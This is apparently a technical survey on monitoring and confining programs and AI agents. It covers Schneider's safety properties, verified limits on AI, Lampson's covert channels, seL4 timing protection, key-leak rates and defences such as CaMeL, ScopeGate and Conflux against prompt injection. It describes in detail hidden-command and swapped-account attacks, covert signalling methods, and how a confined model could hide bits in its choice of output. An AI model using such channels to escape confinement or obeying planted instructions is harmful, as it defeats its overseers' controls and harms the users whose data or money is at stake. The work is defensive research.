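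1. Each run either complies or does not, whatever other runs are possible.
2. Once a partial run has broken the policy, no continuation can put it right. The program might stop at that moment, so the monitor cannot wait to see.
3. Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are "safety properties" in the technical sense that they require some identifiable bad thing never to happen. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. According to Basin et al. (2012), access rules that depend on a program's history belong to the class he identified. The lifetime budget and the ban on sending after reading are examples of such rules.

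| Policy | Safety property? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending never exceeds $1,000 | yes | one particular payment would break the limit |
| No message after reading a file | yes | one particular message would break the rule |
| Every invoice is eventually paid | no | an unpaid invoice might still be paid later |
| Messages reveal nothing about the files | no | this depends on what the program would have sent if the files had been different |
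| Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer | yes | the eleventh second of waiting breaks the rule |

The printer rule shows that being a safety property is necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to enforce a rule. A monitor can stop the program, but the eleventh second will still arrive. If the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, stopping the program would be enough to enforce it.

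The rule about invoices matters more to anyone who wants work done. Schneider gives the example of a service provider that a customer has paid. A monitor can block every action except serving the customer, but it cannot ensure that the provider serves the customer, because the provider can stop. Removing possible runs from a program never breaks a safety property, so a program that does nothing satisfies every safety property.

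An agent can therefore stay within its authority bound and still never start its task, or spend its whole $1,000 on the wrong invoices. A more powerful monitor, which can also insert actions on the program's behalf, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. For instance, a gateway could pay each invoice itself on the due date. It would then have to identify the genuine invoices, which is part of the job the owner gave the agent.

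### The case for verified limits on AI systems

Dalrymple and colleagues wanted guarantees about outcomes as well as rights. They proposed equipping AI systems with a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof doesn't have to explain how the AI system works inside, since the verifier can check its outputs instead.

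The paper's main argument is that testing cannot provide enough assurance. Testers can find failures but can also miss them, especially when an adversary is looking for them. Users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A system might also behave well only because it recognises the test. The paper compares this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade after engineers gained a better theory.

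Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. They suggest that a designer might treat a system's sensors this way, but not its dealings with people. They add that without a world model, a verifier can check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs but not what the outputs bring about. A limit on rights can be checked this way, since the base system checks the request and does not follow its consequences. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. He wants harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, which even a superintelligent adversary could not break.

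Critics doubted that anyone could build the world models. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but the guarantee did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk. Dickson expects at best guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's physical behaviour over short periods.

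In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects that someone still has to show that a world model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort on studying the threats directly, but he wants formal verification as one method among several.

The two sides disagreed most concretely about machines that synthesise DNA, for which Tegmark and his co-author Steve Omohundro had proposed formal guarantees. Dickson thought this required predicting whether an arbitrary sequence would harm a person. That would mean simulating trillions of cells for years, when a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Omohundro replied, in a comment under a later post, that they had meant only that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would refuse all others.

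This turns a question about biology into a question about rights. The proof would show only that the machine never makes a sequence off the list, no matter how many requests it receives or which AI system sends them. Hatfield-Dodds could fairly reply that the problem has moved again, to the board, but the board can take months over each entry and never has to predict what the AI system will ask for. The proof would not cover harm from a sequence that the board approved by mistake, or from a combination of approved sequences.

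Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered the critics in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model does not have to be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, a model can correctly specify that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. She also recommends a monitor that compares measurements with the model and switches to a simpler backup controller when they don't match.

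The oil tank shows how much this can help. Suppose a monitor switches the heater off whenever the thermometer reads above 80°C:

- From 80°C or below, with the heater on, the oil reaches at most 79 + *d* degrees after a minute.
- From anywhere between 80°C and 90°C, with the heater off, it ends below 83 + *d* degrees.

Both results are below 90°C for any disturbance under 7 degrees a minute, whereas the tank without a monitor could tolerate only 2. With the steam leak, the oil would reach 81.5°C, the heater would switch off, and a minute later the oil would be at 77.9°C. The guarantee still depends on a limit to the disturbance, and now on the thermometer as well, but it is much easier to believe that the disturbance will stay within 7 degrees a minute than within 2.

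Ammann accepts that the approach suits only some problems. She names electrical grids, supply chains and research processes as good candidates, because people understand them well scientifically. She rules out chatbots, since natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

One critic, who had attended the workshop where the paper took shape and been offered co-authorship, called the programme "vaporware" in the comments. The critic dismissed the idea that anyone could build useful models that reliably err on the safe side, or specify and verify safety properties that matter. The critic praised run-time monitoring but considered it pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. The tank is a counterexample to that last point, since its wider guarantee exists only because of the monitor. The critic mainly wanted a working demonstration. Another commenter replied that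 the paper was less than a year old, and that projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, would serve as tests.

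## What can a confined program still leak or learn?

No monitor that observes only a single run can enforce a rule like "messages reveal nothing about the files". Schneider's result leaves open how to enforce such a rule.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service that somebody else wrote. The customer can stop the service from reading anything else, but the service may still do its job badly or pass the data to the service's owner. Wrong results are evidence of bad work, but the customer will generally see no sign of a leak.

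### Lampson's list of leaks

Lampson writes of six examples, but his list has seven entries, numbered 0 to 6:

| | What the service does | How its owner gets the data | Kind of channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | remembers the data after the job | calls the service later and asks | storage |
| 1 | writes a file in the owner's directory | reads it at leisure | storage |
| 2 | makes a temporary file and gives the owner access | reads it before the job ends | storage |
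| 3 | sends a message to the owner's program | receives it | storage |
| 4 | encodes the data in the bill | reads the bill | legitimate |
| 5 | opens and closes files that the owner's program also tries to open | notes which attempts fail | storage |
| 6 | varies how hard it works the processor and disk | measures how the system slows down | covert |

Storage channels use state kept by the base system that the service can change and an unconfined program can observe. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Covert channels, in Lampson's sense, were never intended to carry information. Later writers also count the file trick in entry 5 as covert, and they divide covert channels into storage and timing channels, depending on whether the receiver has to measure time.

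Entry 5 works on systems that refuse to let one program write a file while another is reading it. The service needs only the right to read three files that its owner can write, which Lampson calls data, sendclock and receiveclock. To send one bit:

1. The service opens "data" for a 1 or leaves it closed for a 0, then opens "sendclock".
2. The owner's program keeps trying to open "sendclock". When an attempt fails, it tries "data" to learn the bit, then opens "receiveclock" as an acknowledgement.
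3. The service closes "sendclock", the owner's program closes "receiveclock", and both are ready for the next bit.

The channel in entry 6 is noisy because other programs also affect the system's speed. Lampson points out that a suitable code can still get a message through reliably if the service has any effect on performance, though the message may take a very long time.

### Rules for confinement

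A confined program must not keep any information between calls. If it meets that condition, Lampson's simplest sufficient rule is *total isolation*, under which the program makes no calls on any other program. This is impractical because it forbids even requests to the base system, which is involved in reading a disk or sharing the processor.

*Transitivity* relaxes the rule. A confined program may call another program if the customer trusts that program or if it is confined too. The customer has to trust the base system because it cannot be confined, and the base system must block the remaining channels.

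Lampson proposes *masking* for legitimate and covert channels, in which the customer who calls the program determines everything it puts into them. For the bill, a legitimate channel, the customer calculates the amount from a published price list, and the service may refuse the job, as with an ordinary purchase order. If the confined program decides whether to refuse, its answer can still leak one bit. For covert channels, the customer might specify that a job takes exactly ten minutes, and the base system would slow the program down or add unnecessary disk accesses to match. Lampson expected the overhead to be high, and suggested that a customer who can accept some leakage might settle for a limit on the channel's capacity.

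All of this requires listing the channels first. Lampson thought there was probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he treated his own list as complete only for the sake of argument. File locks show the difficulty. Designers add them to keep files consistent, so a list of the system's communication facilities would probably omit them.

### A proof that compares two runs

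A proof can cover channels that nobody has listed. If two runs of a system start out identical except for a secret held by one program, and another program observes exactly the same things in both runs, then no channel in the model carried the secret to it.

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, proved a property of this kind for the kernel's C code. They divide the system into partitions, each with its own threads and memory. Write *s* ~*p* *t* when states *s* and *t* look the same to partition *p*. If no other partition may send information to *p*, and the scheduler's own records also agree in *s* and *t*, the theorem is:

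*s* ~*p* *t* ⟹ *s*′ ~*p* *t*′

Here *s*′ and *t*′ are any states the system can reach from *s* and *t* in the same number of steps. If the policy lets other partitions influence *p*, directly or through intermediaries, then *s* and *t* must agree on those partitions too. The proof shows that the property holds for one step, then extends it by induction. Where the running partition may not influence *p*, the proof relies mostly on the integrity theorem, since nothing *p* can see changes.

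The theorem requires a particular set-up:

- **A fixed schedule.** Partitions take turns in a fixed order, for fixed lengths of time. If one partition's activity could change when another runs, the change would be a signal.
- **No interrupts except the timer.** Device drivers have to check their devices repeatedly instead of waiting for an interrupt.
- **No devices that write to memory directly.**
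- **Spare capabilities.** seL4 destroys an object when somebody deletes the last capability to it, so a deletion can reveal whether another partition also held one. The system's builder therefore puts a copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary into a store that no partition can access.

The proof work brought the deletion problem to light. Partitions may still communicate in one direction, through shared memory or notifications.

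The earlier correctness proof did not establish secrecy. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using the example of a function meant to return a random number. If its specification allows any integer, code that returns a secret integer correctly implements it. Murray and colleagues spent about 23 of the project's 51 person-months removing such freedom from seL4's specification.

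The theorem covers the contents of registers and memory, and measures time only in timer ticks. Two runs can therefore be identical in the model even if one is slower. For example, the kernel ignores interrupts during most of a system call, so a partition that makes a call just before its turn ends can delay the next partition, which can detect the delay. Shared caches are another timing channel. Murray and colleagues argued that, on ordinary modern hardware, one could at best expect to reduce the capacity of such channels.

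### Closing timing channels

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. In the usual attack, the receiver fills the cache with its own data, waits while the sender runs, and then times its reads of that data. Slow reads show that the sender displaced something, and the sender can choose what to displace.

*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) describes defences built into an experimental version of seL4. The kernel divides the large caches between programs, clears the small ones at each switch, and then waits until a fixed time before starting the next program. The wait is needed because clearing a cache takes longer when it contains more changed data.

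Each program also needs its own copy of the kernel. When two programs had separate parts of the cache but shared the kernel's code, one could signal to the other by choosing which system call to make. On an Intel chip, this channel carried 0.79 bits per 2-millisecond round, or 395 bits per second. Separate kernels reduced that to 0.0006 bits per round. With half the cache each, most benchmark programs ran less than 2 per cent slower, although one ran 5.5 per cent slower when the test included switching and waiting.

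One Intel channel stayed open at about 0.05 bits per round. Ge and colleagues attribute it to the prefetcher, a circuit that guesses which data a program will need next and that the kernel could not reset. To remedy this kind of leak in hardware, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, added one instruction to a commercial RISC-V processor design that reorders instructions for speed. The instruction clears the hidden state inside the core, including a table of where the program's registers are, so the kernel first saves the registers to memory and restores them afterwards. In their tests, leakage through three components of the core fell below measurement noise. Benchmarks ran 1.0 per cent slower on average, and all slowed by less than 1.6 per cent.

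Measurements can only show that a particular timing attack failed. Buckley and colleagues set out to prove that every such attack fails, without relying on an exact model of the chip, which manufacturers do not publish. They track the set of addresses that the kernel might touch while serving a program. If that set always stays inside the program's own share of memory, and the hardware can clear or divide everything else, then no timing signal passes. Their proof assumes a kernel that meets these requirements, and it covers only one processor core and programs that are not allowed to communicate.

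Allowing messages in only one direction is harder, because the time needed to deliver a notification can depend on the receiver's state. The sender may then learn something about the receiver, which is the kind of backward flow that Miller and Shapiro's data diode is meant to prevent.

The proof for seL4 itself is unfinished. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that a RISC-V research platform now has the hardware features that the Intel and Arm chips lacked. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection*, Sison (2026) explains that the original plan caused more than 685 breakages in existing proofs, beyond those the team had already repaired. The team has yet to verify the one-way messages. The work does not cover heat, power use or sound, which a receiver close to the machine might measure.

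### A key is data

A program can use a timing channel to learn a secret it has no right to read. Ge and colleagues reproduced an attack on GnuPG, an encryption program, in which a spy program on another processor core timed its own accesses to a shared cache. While decrypting a file, GnuPG called a squaring function repeatedly. The gap after a call was long for each 1 in the secret key and short for each 0, so the spy could read the key from the gaps. Dividing the cache closed the channel.

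Such an attack does not change the access graph, yet a spy that has the key can decrypt whatever others encrypted for its owner. Passwords and API keys (strings that identify a customer to a web service) raise the same problem, because the service accepts them from whoever presents them. Any channel that carries data can therefore carry the right to use the service, just as Q could send the long-number capability through the data diode.

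A reference that the program cannot read avoids this. As Murray and colleagues put it, a seL4 program can fabricate an address but never a capability. If the program leaks the address of a capability, such as "slot 5", the outsider learns only a number, which refers to a slot in the outsider's own store.

Web services cannot inspect another machine's kernel, so an agent that uses them needs another arrangement, such as a broker that holds the key and makes requests for the agent, as the payment gateway did with the bank credentials. The agent never sees the key if the broker also removes it from error messages and replies. A careless broker can still become a confused deputy.

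Another arrangement ties a token to its holder's private key. The service accepts the token only with a fresh signature from that key, so a copy of the token is useless alone. This protects against leaks only if the agent cannot read the key, since otherwise it could leak both. A special chip or a broker can hold the key and make the signatures. Each signature should cover one particular request and expire quickly, because the agent could leak signatures too.

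| What the agent has | What an outsider gains if the agent leaks everything it can read |
|---|---|
| The key as text | full use of the key, from anywhere, until somebody cancels it |
| An unreadable reference | no right |
| Access to a broker | no key, only the answers the agent received |
| A token and a private key it can read | full use of both |
| A token and a separate signer | a token that is useless without new signatures |

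None of these prevents the agent from using its own rights on an outsider's behalf, as Alice did when she read a file for Bob. But the outsider's access ends when the owner stops the agent, whereas a copied key would keep working.

### How long a key takes to leak

An agent that can read a random 256-bit key can still leak it even if the owner has closed every overt channel and only a slow covert one remains. Leaking the whole key takes 256 seconds at 1 bit per second, or 25,600 seconds (a little over seven hours) at 0.01 bits per second.

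Key rotation means replacing the key at regular intervals. Part of an old key gives no help with a new one, so the outsider has to start again each time. A rotation every hour has very different effects at the two rates:

| | 1 bit per second | 0.01 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Time to send the whole key | 4 min 16 s | 7 h 6 min 40 s |
| Bits sent before an hourly rotation | all 256 | 36 |
| Bits still unknown at rotation | 0 | 220 |
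| Time left to use the stolen key | 55 min 44 s | none |
| Longest interval that keeps 128 bits unknown | 2 min 8 s | 3 h 33 min 20 s |

The last row matters because an outsider can guess the missing bits. At 1 bit per second, rotation every four minutes would stop the transfer after 240 bits, but the remaining 16 bits have only 65,536 possible values, and the outsider could try them all unless the service limited attempts. Guessing 128 unknown bits is infeasible.

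A small leak per round can also add up. Ge and colleagues measured 0.0006 bits per round with their defences in place, a result they call closed or negligible. At 500 rounds per second, that would amount to 0.3 bits per second. If that were a real signal and not a measurement artefact, a perfect code could send the key in about 14 minutes.

A limit on a channel's rate, like the daily spending quota, still lets the total grow with time. For keys, rotation makes the limit a lasting one, because the owner can make what has leaked worthless. A diary's contents can't be replaced, and at 0.01 bits per second, about 39 kilobytes would leak in a year, roughly 20 pages of plain text.

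The calculation also assumes that no ordinary message can carry the key. An agent that is allowed to send email can put all 256 bits in a single message as 64 characters.

### When one bit is enough

A single leaked bit can be damaging if it answers a sensitive yes-or-no question, whereas a partly leaked key is useless. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives the examples of whether somebody has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. At 0.01 bits per second, leaking either answer takes 100 seconds.

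He argues that a limit on leaked bits supports a limit on harm only under at least one of three conditions:

- The sender does not choose strategically what to leak.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful question without discussing it.
- The channel's remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful answer.

For a yes-or-no question, meeting the last condition means closing the channel almost completely. Schroeder de Witt thinks capable AI agents will often fail the other two, because they can work out which fact matters most and expect a similar agent to look for it.

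His argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiment. It also applies to ordinary programs, though he sees no reason for one to prefer a credit score to an arbitrary fragment of the record. The owner of Lampson's service could have written it to pick the score. An AI agent might also make that choice without anyone having planned it. In either case, he is right that a designer has to ask what a few bits could reveal, as well as how many can escape.

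### Output that comes with a proof

Lampson's masking rule has a recent counterpart for AI systems, called formal confinement. The idea is to keep a language model in a box and release its output only with a machine-checked proof that the output meets a specification. The notes of the *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2025) describe an interface in which the user supplies a precondition, which states what inputs are allowed, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. The model returns a program and a proof that if the precondition holds before the program runs, the postcondition holds afterwards. An ordinary proof checker outside the box accepts or rejects the pair, so nobody has to trust the model.

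The prototype uses a toy programming language, in which it meets Lampson's rules almost automatically. According to the meetup notes, the method did not work well with the leading models of the time. The prototype's developers measured how much more work a model needed to supply the proof once it had the program, and reported ratios between 1.5 and 4.2.

The check covers the legitimate channel, and only as far as the specification determines the output. Let the postcondition be that *m* is the larger of *a* and *b*. Both of these programs satisfy it:

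- `if a > b then m := a else m := b`
- `if b > a then m := b else m := a`

The model can send one bit to anyone who sees the code by choosing between two programs that both pass the check. A longer program with 256 such choices could carry a 256-bit key, and every version would pass. The text of the proof gives the model more choices. The user can close this route by running the program inside the box and releasing only *m*, because the specification leaves the model no choice about *m*.

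The checker also does not control how long the model takes to answer, or whether it answers at all. A user could hide the delay by releasing every answer at a fixed time, but a failure to produce any valid proof would still be visible.

In a language with network access, a program could compute *m* correctly and also send *a* and *b* to a stranger, unless the specification forbids it or the base system withholds that access. Nobody knows how to write a postcondition for much of what people want from an agent, such as a reply to a customer's complaint. Many different replies would be acceptable, so an agent can hide a message in its choice among them.

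## How can an agent that reads hostile text be kept from misusing the rights it holds?

A broker can keep a key away from an agent, but the agent may still use the broker on behalf of a stranger whose e-mail it has just read. Withdrawing the agent's access to the broker would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from doing its work.

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 leave the agent its rights and control how the text it reads can affect their use.

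### An invoice by e-mail

Suppose that Dana runs a small firm. Her agent may read her mailbox, send mail and make payments from the firm's account. A supplier, Alder Paper, e-mails an invoice for £480, payable to account 1111, and Dana tells the agent to pay it. A thief who controls account 9999 could attack in two ways:

- **Hidden command.** Text in the e-mail tells the model to send £5,000 to account 9999 as well.
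- **Swapped account.** The thief breaks into Alder's mailbox and sends an ordinary-looking invoice for £480, payable to account 9999.

Either way, the agent uses only rights that Dana gave it, so the attack succeeds without breaking any limit on its tools. The agent is a confused deputy, acting for whoever wrote the e-mail. The swapped account would work even against a model that could recognise every planted instruction, because Dana did ask for the invoice to be paid, and the model pays it using the account details it found, which are the thief's.

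### Tools open to the model

In the simplest design, the owner gives the model a list of tools, and ordinary software runs whatever call the model proposes. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls this "capability gating" and distinguishes it from "per-call authorization", which decides whether a particular call with particular values may go ahead. "Capability" has a weaker meaning here than in seL4 or CHERI. The account number in a proposed payment is plain text that anybody can write, so the payment tool resembles `cp`, which receives a file's name and uses its own rights to access the file.

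Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three widely available toolkits for building agents, each at fixed versions. He asked whether the software checks the values in each call against a rule, and refuses if the check fails, before it runs the tool. None of the three does this by default:

- **LangChain and LangGraph** look up the tool by name, usually check that the values have the right format, and run it. A developer can add a step for human approval.
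- **LlamaIndex** checks that a tool of that name exists and passes it the model's values.
- **Stripe Agent Toolkit**, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, limits the kinds of action and the scope of the key. It then forwards the model's choice of amount, customer and payment. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may add checks.

To demonstrate the gap, he built a LangChain tool that changes a merchant's payout account and connected it to a simulated merchant. He then supplied a fixed model output naming an attacker's account, and LangChain's normal software applied the change. He used a fixed output because he was testing the software, not the model.

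He also estimated how often models make such proposals in a separate test of 27 models, using injected text that presented the forbidden action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3 per cent of trials on average. The 15 flagship models averaged 18.9 per cent, with some much higher and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at zero. These attempts were made in a sandbox against one author's set of attacks, and they do not measure how often real systems are breached.

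His remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program between the model and the tools that checks five things:

1. The operator has listed the tool.
2. Restricted values, such as account numbers, are on the operator's lists.
3. The amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires one, the call carries a trusted key that prevents the same action from running twice.
5. Anything that has not passed every check is refused.

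ScopeGate stopped the same change of account. It also refused all 48 calls in a fixed set of attempts to get past it, using tricks such as changed letter case, invisible characters and malformed amounts. An earlier version had allowed a payment whose amount was "not a number", because that special value is never greater than any ceiling. In a further test, a model playing the attacker received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls that the model proposed. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls. Mellafe Zuvic notes that these counts cover only the attacks he tried.

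For Dana, a list of payees that contains account 1111 stops both attacks. The list must not depend on anything a model wrote, or a thief could add an account to it the same way he put one into the payment. A new supplier's first invoice therefore has to wait until a person adds the supplier's account. The list also cannot stop Alder from overcharging, as long as the amount is below the ceiling.

### A plan written before the agent reads anything

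CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, stops the hidden command by dividing the work between two models. The "privileged" model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. For Dana's request, that program might look like this:

```
mail    = find_mail(from = "Alder Paper", about = "invoice")
details = extract(mail, fields = [account, amount])
pay(details.account, details.amount)
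```

A separate interpreter runs the program. When the interpreter reaches `extract`, it passes the e-mail to the "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return the requested fields. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may receive it. Before running a tool, the interpreter applies the policy function that the developers wrote for that tool, which can refuse the call based on the labels.

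The thief's e-mail arrives after the program is complete, so it cannot add a line that pays £5,000. It can still affect what `extract` returns, for instance by stating that Alder's account has changed to 9999, which could send Alder's payment to the wrong account.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrated an attack on CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker had inserted text with a different ID into that message. CaMeL wrote the correct plan, read the message, and gave the attacker access.

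The tool's policy determines whether such an attack works. Tallam and Miller (2025) write in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL by default rejects any call whose arguments derive from untrusted data. (Both work for a security company, and this is not the Miller who wrote *Robust Composition*.) Then the attack on the front door should fail, but so should Dana's honest payment, because the correct account number also comes from an e-mail. If the policy accepts data from e-mails, both Alder and the thief get paid. Dana could write a policy that accepts only known suppliers' accounts, as ScopeGate's list does.

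CaMeL also cannot carry out a request like "do whatever Alder asks in its e-mail", because the privileged model would need to read the e-mail to write the plan. It also treats the user's request as trusted, so if Dana pastes a stranger's text into her instructions, that text reaches the privileged model. Tallam and Miller recommend screening requests for suspicious phrases, but this would again rely on a filter that can miss attacks.

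### Code that a compiler checks

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the agent writes its actions as Scala programs and a compiler checks each program before it runs. The agent can reach files, the network and other programs only through capabilities, which are ordinary values in the program. The type of each function lists the capabilities it may use. A function with an empty list is "pure", meaning it can compute a result but cannot write a file, send a message or otherwise affect anything outside itself.

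TACIT wraps sensitive data in a container called `Classified`. The agent can process the contents only by passing the container a pure function, and the result comes back wrapped:

```
invoice = readClassified("invoice.txt")
invoice.map(text => text.toUpperCase)    // accepted
invoice.map(text => post(text))          // rejected: "post" uses the network
```

The compiler rejects the last line regardless of why the agent wrote it. This is Lampson's total isolation applied to a single function. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents, but the agent's model receives only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)". A second model, which the user trusts with the data, can summarise wrapped text and return a wrapped summary.

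Types also limit how long access lasts. A program can open a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to carry that access out of the block, even inside a function that the program might call later.

These guarantees depend on three properties of the language:

- **Capability safety:** programs cannot forge capabilities or drop them from a function's type.
- **Capability completeness:** capabilities control every effect that matters for safety, apart from a few that the system contains while the program runs.
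- **Local purity:** the language can state that a particular piece of code uses no capabilities.

Full Scala does not guarantee capability safety, so agents may use only a "safe mode" without unchecked type conversions and similar features. Researchers have machine-checked proofs about the underlying type system. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends that system so that types can refer to whole kinds of capability, for example to rule out one kind of effect, and proves the extension type-safe in the proof checker Lean 4. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides capability safety and local purity. Users also have to trust the compiler and any library code that a programmer has marked as safe.

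In their test version of a bank and an office, e-mails and files arrive wrapped, but the payment function takes the payee as plain text. Dana's agent therefore cannot move the account number from the invoice into a payment, because it cannot unwrap the text, and sending money is an effect, which cannot happen inside `map`. It can only show the invoice to Dana, who can then state the payee herself. The hidden command never reaches the agent's model, but Dana still sees the swapped account number and has to notice that it is wrong.

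This protection applies only to what the interface wraps. If e-mails arrived as plain text, the model would read the hidden command, and a program that paid account 9999 would pass the compiler's check because the agent has the right to pay.

### Asking whose data influenced the action

In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) propose that an agent may take an action only if everyone whose data influenced it is allowed to take that action. These permissions come from the organisation's existing access-control system, so nobody has to write a separate policy for the agent.

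In symbols, let *P*(*u*, *a*) mean that person *u* may perform action *a*. Let *DC*(*e*, *a*) be the "decision context", the set of people whose recorded information reached the agent during the run *e* or supplied the important arguments of *a*. The program that enforces the rule permits *a* only if

*P*(*u*, *a*) holds for every *u* in *DC*(*e*, *a*).

Suppose that Dana may pay, order stock and update records, that her assistant Omar may order stock and update records, and that Alder may do none of these. The agent's rights shrink as it reads:

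| Step | What the agent reads | People in the context | Actions the agent may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Dana's request | Dana | pay, order stock, update records |
| 1 | a note from Omar | Dana, Omar | order stock, update records |
| 2 | Alder's invoice | Dana, Omar, Alder | none |

Adding a person can only reduce the actions the agent may take, so Buckley and Schroeder de Witt recommend planning the order in which the agent reads. If Dana's request contains the account and the amount, the agent can pay first and read the mailbox afterwards. It could also read the invoice in a separate branch of the run, if the payment doesn't depend on the invoice.

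Their theorem defines privilege escalation as an action that some influencing person was not allowed to take at that moment. It states that no such action occurs if five assumptions hold:

- **Mediation.** Every action covered by the rule passes through the enforcing program. Separate checks on reading, visibility, consent and arguments must also allow it.
- **Accurate provenance.** The system records who supplied every input that influenced the model's proposal or the action. This includes inputs that affected the choice of tool, recipient or next step. A copy keeps all the authors of its original.
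- **Conformance.** The software really applies the rule above.
- **Binding and rechecking.** The action that runs is the one the system checked, and the permissions cannot change between the final check and the action.
- **A known context.** The system knows at least one person in the context, and nobody in it is unknown.

The proof is again by induction, with the invariant that the context includes everyone who has influenced the run so far. Reading a document adds its authors to the context, and calling the model adds no rights. When the agent proposes an action, the rule allows it only if everyone in the context has permission for it. By the provenance assumption, the context includes everyone who influenced that action. The result therefore holds for any number of actions and any model, even one that obeys every planted instruction.

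Mediation and conformance correspond to the conditions on the toy system. Accurate provenance is a new requirement, because the limits on a program's rights in the earlier proofs did not depend on why the program acted.

Under this rule, the agent refuses to pay account 9999, but it also refuses to pay Alder, because Alder has no right to spend Dana's money. The rule is better suited to work inside an organisation. In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status taken from Ben's report, and the update goes ahead if both Ava and Ben are allowed to make it.

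The theorem also does not prevent every misuse. Permission concerns kinds of action, so if an employee who may make payments sends the agent a fraudulent invoice, the rule allows the payment. The separate check on arguments would have to catch the wrong account. The theorem does not cover messages, so it would not stop an assistant from forwarding last month's invoices to a stranger. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt leave that to the checks on visibility and consent.

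No experiment yet shows the defence working on a real task. The paper's runs on AgentDojo, a common benchmark for planted instructions, were read-only, so they could not show whether the defence's checks on actions such as payments work. The other tests explored small formal models of the defence, one of which has a single person, action and permission. The paper acknowledges these limits and claims only the conditional theorem and the tools for checking it.

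### Why the check needs information the model lacks

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also argue that defences inside the model cannot provide this guarantee. The model can receive exactly the same text in two runs, once from somebody authorised to take the requested action and once from an attacker who is not. A deterministic check that uses only the user's request and what the model receives must give the same answer in both runs, so it either allows the unauthorised action or blocks the legitimate one.

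The paper concludes that no check without information about who wrote the text can guarantee that unauthorised actions never happen. Its argument shows only that such a check can't be both safe and useful, since one that refuses everything would prevent all unauthorised actions. Better training would not supply the missing information, and neither would a sender's name inside the text, since an attacker can type any name.

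If Dana may both pay an invoice and dispute it, the record of people and permissions does not show which she wants to do, so the model has to choose.

The rule has a precedent in Kenneth Biba's work on integrity from the 1970s. Under his low-water-mark rule, a program's integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it reads and never rises again. Under both rules, reading can reduce what a program may do but never increase it.

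Biba's rule reduces everything to an integrity level, whereas Conflux tracks each person's identity. If one colleague may only make payments and another may only delete records, neither is more trustworthy than the other, and under Conflux an agent influenced by both may do neither. LOMAC, a system from 2000, applied Biba's rule to ordinary operating systems and, according to Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, faced the same conflict between security and usefulness.

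### Labels on data and tools

FIDES, a 2025 system by Manuel Costa and colleagues, enforces policies when an agent calls a tool, as CaMeL does. It labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and its policies specify which labels each tool accepts. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe its guarantees as integrity noninterference, which means that untrusted data cannot change protected results, and explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of secret data. Unlike Conflux, FIDES does not check whether each person behind the data may take the action, because its policies concern labels.

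Ji and colleagues' SEAgent records each run as a graph of users, agents, tools and databases, with an arrow for every flow of information. It labels tools by properties such as how sensitive they are and whether their results come from unfiltered external sources. A policy describes a forbidden path through the graph. One of the standard policies blocks any path from an unfiltered external source to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.

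If Dana's mailbox counts as an unfiltered source and the payment tool as highly sensitive, this policy blocks the legitimate invoice along with both attacks. SEAgent allows any action that matches no policy, so a missing label or policy can let a harmful action through, whereas ScopeGate blocks anything its operator has not listed.

Here is what happens to Dana's invoice in each design:

| Design | Honest invoice | Hidden command | Swapped account |
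|---|---|---|---|
| Tools open to the model | paid | thief paid if the model obeys | thief paid |
| Tools behind a fixed list of payees | paid, if 1111 is on the list | refused | refused |
| CaMeL, accepting e-mail data in payments | paid | no extra payment, but the account may change | thief paid |
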